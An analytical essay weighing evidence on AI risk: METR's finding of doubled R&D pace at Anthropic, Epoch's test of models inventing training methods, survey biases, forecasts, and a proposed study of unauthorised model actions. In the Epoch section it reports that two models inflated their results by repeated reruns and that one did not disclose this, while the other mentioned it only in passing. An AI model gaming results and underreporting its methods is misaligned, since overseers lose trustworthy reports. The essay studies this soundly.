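METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had been rising 1.9 times as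 fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, since a fifth of the extra 0.9 is 0.18. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

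Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress that October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and it credited an unusually high score for its newest model to more computing power and organisational investment. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, gave a different impression in an interview that The News International reported in November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

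*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI rather than a study of a company's records. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

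Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical runs. If a useless method's scores average zero with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its own.

Nobody can repeat this experiment exactly with newer models, because a published experiment may end up in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, but its training data probably included a description of the human method, and it probably built on a partial version of that method. In medicine, a second team can give the same drug to new patients, but repeating this experiment requires a discovery that nobody has published yet.

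These findings can all be true. METR measured improvement on tasks with clear answers. AI could speed up those tasks by writing code and running experiments that humans had thought of, while Epoch asked for a new idea and the work to prove it. Google and Anthropic may also use AI differently. But Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each track progress with an internal index, and in November OpenAI published its measurements of AI's effect on its research (*Research acceleration*, 2026). An outside group that scored all three companies' unreleased models on one index could tell whether the companies really differ or just measure differently.

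Research groups' results don't always match what their funding would predict. Epoch AI has had grants from Coefficient Giving, yet it found that AI is far from automating AI research, which doesn't help anyone who wants to raise the alarm. Redwood Research, which has the same large donor, doubted a claim that AI help was as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. METR's result surprised some of the people who worry most about AI risk, which suggests that they had not made up their minds in advance. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

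### What the company lets outsiders see

METR says it took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the data analysis. Access matters more than payment here, because Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help competitors go faster. METR could disclose the removals and list the kinds of evidence that were missing.

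The reason is plausible, but readers mostly have to trust METR's conclusion. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's operations in Britain and Ireland, wrote on December 4 that the company accepted "that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

A company can also influence evaluations without paying for a result, by choosing which evaluators get access. It may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it, which would leave the evaluators less likely to criticize it. METR's case offers some evidence against this selection by access. In May, METR (2026) published a review saying that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research, and in August Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But this is only one evaluator at one company, and outsiders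 don't know which evaluators other companies have turned away.

Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full report. A less drastic remedy would be to have a second evaluator, preferably one that doubts AI is accelerating, examine the same files under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own conclusion. Readers could then compare the two conclusions, and competitors would learn no more than they do now.

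### Surveys of researchers, sorted by sponsor

The most quoted figure about experts' fears comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism. It surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and half put the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Some researchers told Scientific American that the survey's funding and framing had biased it (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

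About 20,000 researchers were invited, and about one in seven replied. The true share who would answer 5% or more is 7% if none of those who didn't reply would, and 93% if all of them would. It is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but no one can tell from the survey alone how far it is from 50%.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an existential threat. If many sceptics did the same, the figure is too high. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspects that busy senior people were less likely to reply, which could bias the figure in either direction.

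The wording of the questions also affected the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), the survey's own paper, reports that a different group of respondents was asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for an AI catastrophe of any kind, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Respondents also gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116. People whose answers shift this much with the wording don't have precise probabilities in mind. Dietterich doubts that most of them were doing a careful risk analysis.

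None of this shows that the sponsor's money changed the answers. To test that, one would compare surveys that asked the same question for different sponsors. A publicly funded study by a University College London team, published in 2025, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. They were much more positive about AI than the British public, and few named existential risk as their main concern. These results may partly contradict those of AI Impacts, but the two teams asked different questions. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still be more concerned about disinformation, which is already happening. The London survey also relied on volunteers, so despite its public funding, its results could also be skewed by who chose to reply.

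In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that the long-run effect of machines as capable as humans would be "extremely bad," with extinction as the example. The median answer was 5% each time. Spending on AI safety grew many times over in those years, so the money doesn't seem to have raised the typical researcher's estimate. But AI Impacts was involved in all three surveys, and a bias in how it recruits people could have affected them all equally.

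Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, answered that beliefs at AI Impacts vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI extinction risk. Her critics could settle the point about framing cheaply by having a neutral university send AI Impacts' question to a random half of a sample and a question written by Dietterich to the other half.

### Forecasts that have come due

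In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 "superforecasters," people with an excellent record on short-term political and economic questions, and 80 specialists, mostly in fields related to catastrophic risk. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

The participants also forecast nearer events, and in 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. The specialists had given about an 8.6% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the superforecasters had given 2.3%.

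That result favours the specialists' view of AI progress by 8.6 to 2.3, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. It favours their view of extinction much less, because someone can expect very rapid progress and still expect people to keep control. Across all the questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy and how worried they were. So neither the worried nor the unworried can dismiss the other side as bad forecasters.

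If the tournament had shown that the most accurate participants were much more worried, that would have been decent evidence that the worry was justified, though not conclusive, because skill at predicting benchmark scores two years ahead may not carry over to events that have never happened.

The institute's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which considers AI a serious threat. A funder seeking propaganda would not have wanted the superforecasters' low estimate, but the institute published it prominently.

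### Private records

Judge Kessler had tens of millions of pages from the tobacco companies. The public record of what AI companies privately believe is tiny by comparison, and much of it comes from emails released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Musk he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that he would prefer someone other than Google to develop it first. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they feared the company structure he wanted could give him absolute control over human-level AI.

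If company leaders had invented the danger for commercial reasons, their private messages would probably have been dismissive or cynical. These messages were not, and OpenAI's founders discussed extreme power and loss of control years before the company had a product to advertise. But Altman was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and whose money he wanted, so his email is weaker evidence of sincerity than a tobacco chemist's memo to his own boss. Both sides in the lawsuit also chose which messages to publicise. The emails are little evidence of whether the fear is justified, because the founders were mostly exchanging opinions, whereas Exxon's scientists built models that others could later check against measured temperatures.

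The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report allow a more useful comparison. In the public version, from August 2026, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was only just under two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

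As at Exxon, the private document is more worrying than the public one, although the gap is far smaller. Anthropic also had a reason to stay below the threshold that its safety policy sets for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

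On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That statement is more credible than a speech because a false statement in such a filing can lead to lawsuits. General warnings in the same kind of document are much weaker evidence of what executives believe. Investors can sue over an omitted risk, so lawyers tell companies to list every risk they can think of, and a company will warn about catastrophic AI whether or not its executives worry about it.

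### Why nobody agrees on what the companies want

Alarm about AI could help AI companies by impressing investors and burdening smaller rivals, as their critics argue, but it could also hurt them. Customers want products that stay within their instructions, and courts may ask why a company sold something it had called a threat. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with both incentives. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier," yet its August report gave the public the more reassuring description of its figures.

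Readers therefore have to examine each alarming statement from a company, and its consequences, before counting it as a finding against interest or dismissing it as marketing. OpenAI's "Critical" rating would be hard to dismiss as marketing if it led to delays or restrictions that reduced the company's sales. If it did not reduce sales, the AISI test is better support for it than any theory about OpenAI's motives.

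### Why no registry can test extinction

Danish researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children because there were many of both, and some of each developed autism. The claim that advanced AI could kill everyone can't be tested this way, because we can't compare civilisations with and without it, and nobody would be left to record the result if everyone died.

Waiting doesn't help much either. If the superforecasters are right, the chance that humanity avoids extinction from AI until 2100 is 99.62%, and if the AI specialists are right, it is 97%. Seeing humanity survive would then have a likelihood ratio of

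$$\frac{0.9962}{0.97} \approx 1.03$$

in favour of the superforecasters. Someone who began at even odds would end the century 50.7% confident that they had been right. The test works better against extreme forecasts. A person who says that extinction is 90% likely by 2035 gives survival only a 10% chance, so reaching 2036 would be strong evidence against that forecast.

Researchers can test the steps that could lead to a catastrophe, such as whether models disobey instructions when their inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring them. People who disagree about the risk of extinction usually disagree about some of these steps too.

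### A study that both sides design

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what each result would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute tried part of this in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. The participants spent weeks looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but no single question would have closed more than a small part of the gap between the groups.

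The next step is to run the experiment. A good subject would be whether advanced models take serious unauthorised actions when they have no reason to suspect a test. It could work like this:

1. A donor who fears AI and an investor who thinks the fears are overblown each pay half. A university holds the money, and neither funder can stop publication.
2. The AI companies agree in advance to provide their models, and a panel with members from both sides has to approve any redaction.
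3. The tasks come from the ordinary work of volunteer businesses, in copies of their systems that can't affect anyone outside. Each side can reject tasks that look like traps or that make misbehaviour impossible.
4. Both sides agree on what counts as serious, for example stealing a password in order to get around a restriction. Judges classify the incidents without knowing which model was involved.
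5. Everyone registers a prediction before the first run.

Suppose the study has 30,000 tasks. The worried side expects one serious incident in every 3,000, or ten in total, and the sceptics expect one in 100,000, or 0.3 in total. If the incidents are independent and $m$ is the expected number, the chance of seeing at least three is

$$1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right).$$

The chance of three or more incidents is 99.7% if the worried side is right and 0.4% if the sceptics are. Three or more would therefore favour the worried side by about 280 to 1, and two or fewer would favour the sceptics by about 360 to 1. These rates are invented, and real participants would have to choose their own. They should count repeated failures in the same situation only once, because one quirk in a model could produce dozens of them, as Mythos 5's nine bad runs in a single evaluation suggest.

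The participants would then state how each result would change their estimate of catastrophe. A sceptic at 0.4% might agree to move to 2% after three or more incidents, and a worrier at 20% might agree to fall to 10% after two or fewer. Probability theory limits what they can promise. If $q$ is the chance a person gives to three or more incidents, their current estimate must equal

$$q \times (\text{estimate after three or more}) + (1-q) \times (\text{estimate after two or fewer}).$$

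A worrier who puts the risk at 20%, thinks three or more incidents are 80% likely, and would drop to 10% without them can rise only to 22.5% if they happen, because the 20% already takes most of that bad news into account. A sceptic who puts the risk at about 0.4%, gives the incidents a 10% chance, and would rise to 2% if they happened has to fall to about 0.2% if they don't.

The organisers would have to repeat the study with each new generation of models, since good behaviour by a model in 2027 is little evidence of how its successor will behave. Some people will say that no result could change their minds. Their position is consistent, but the organisers should choose other people to design the study.
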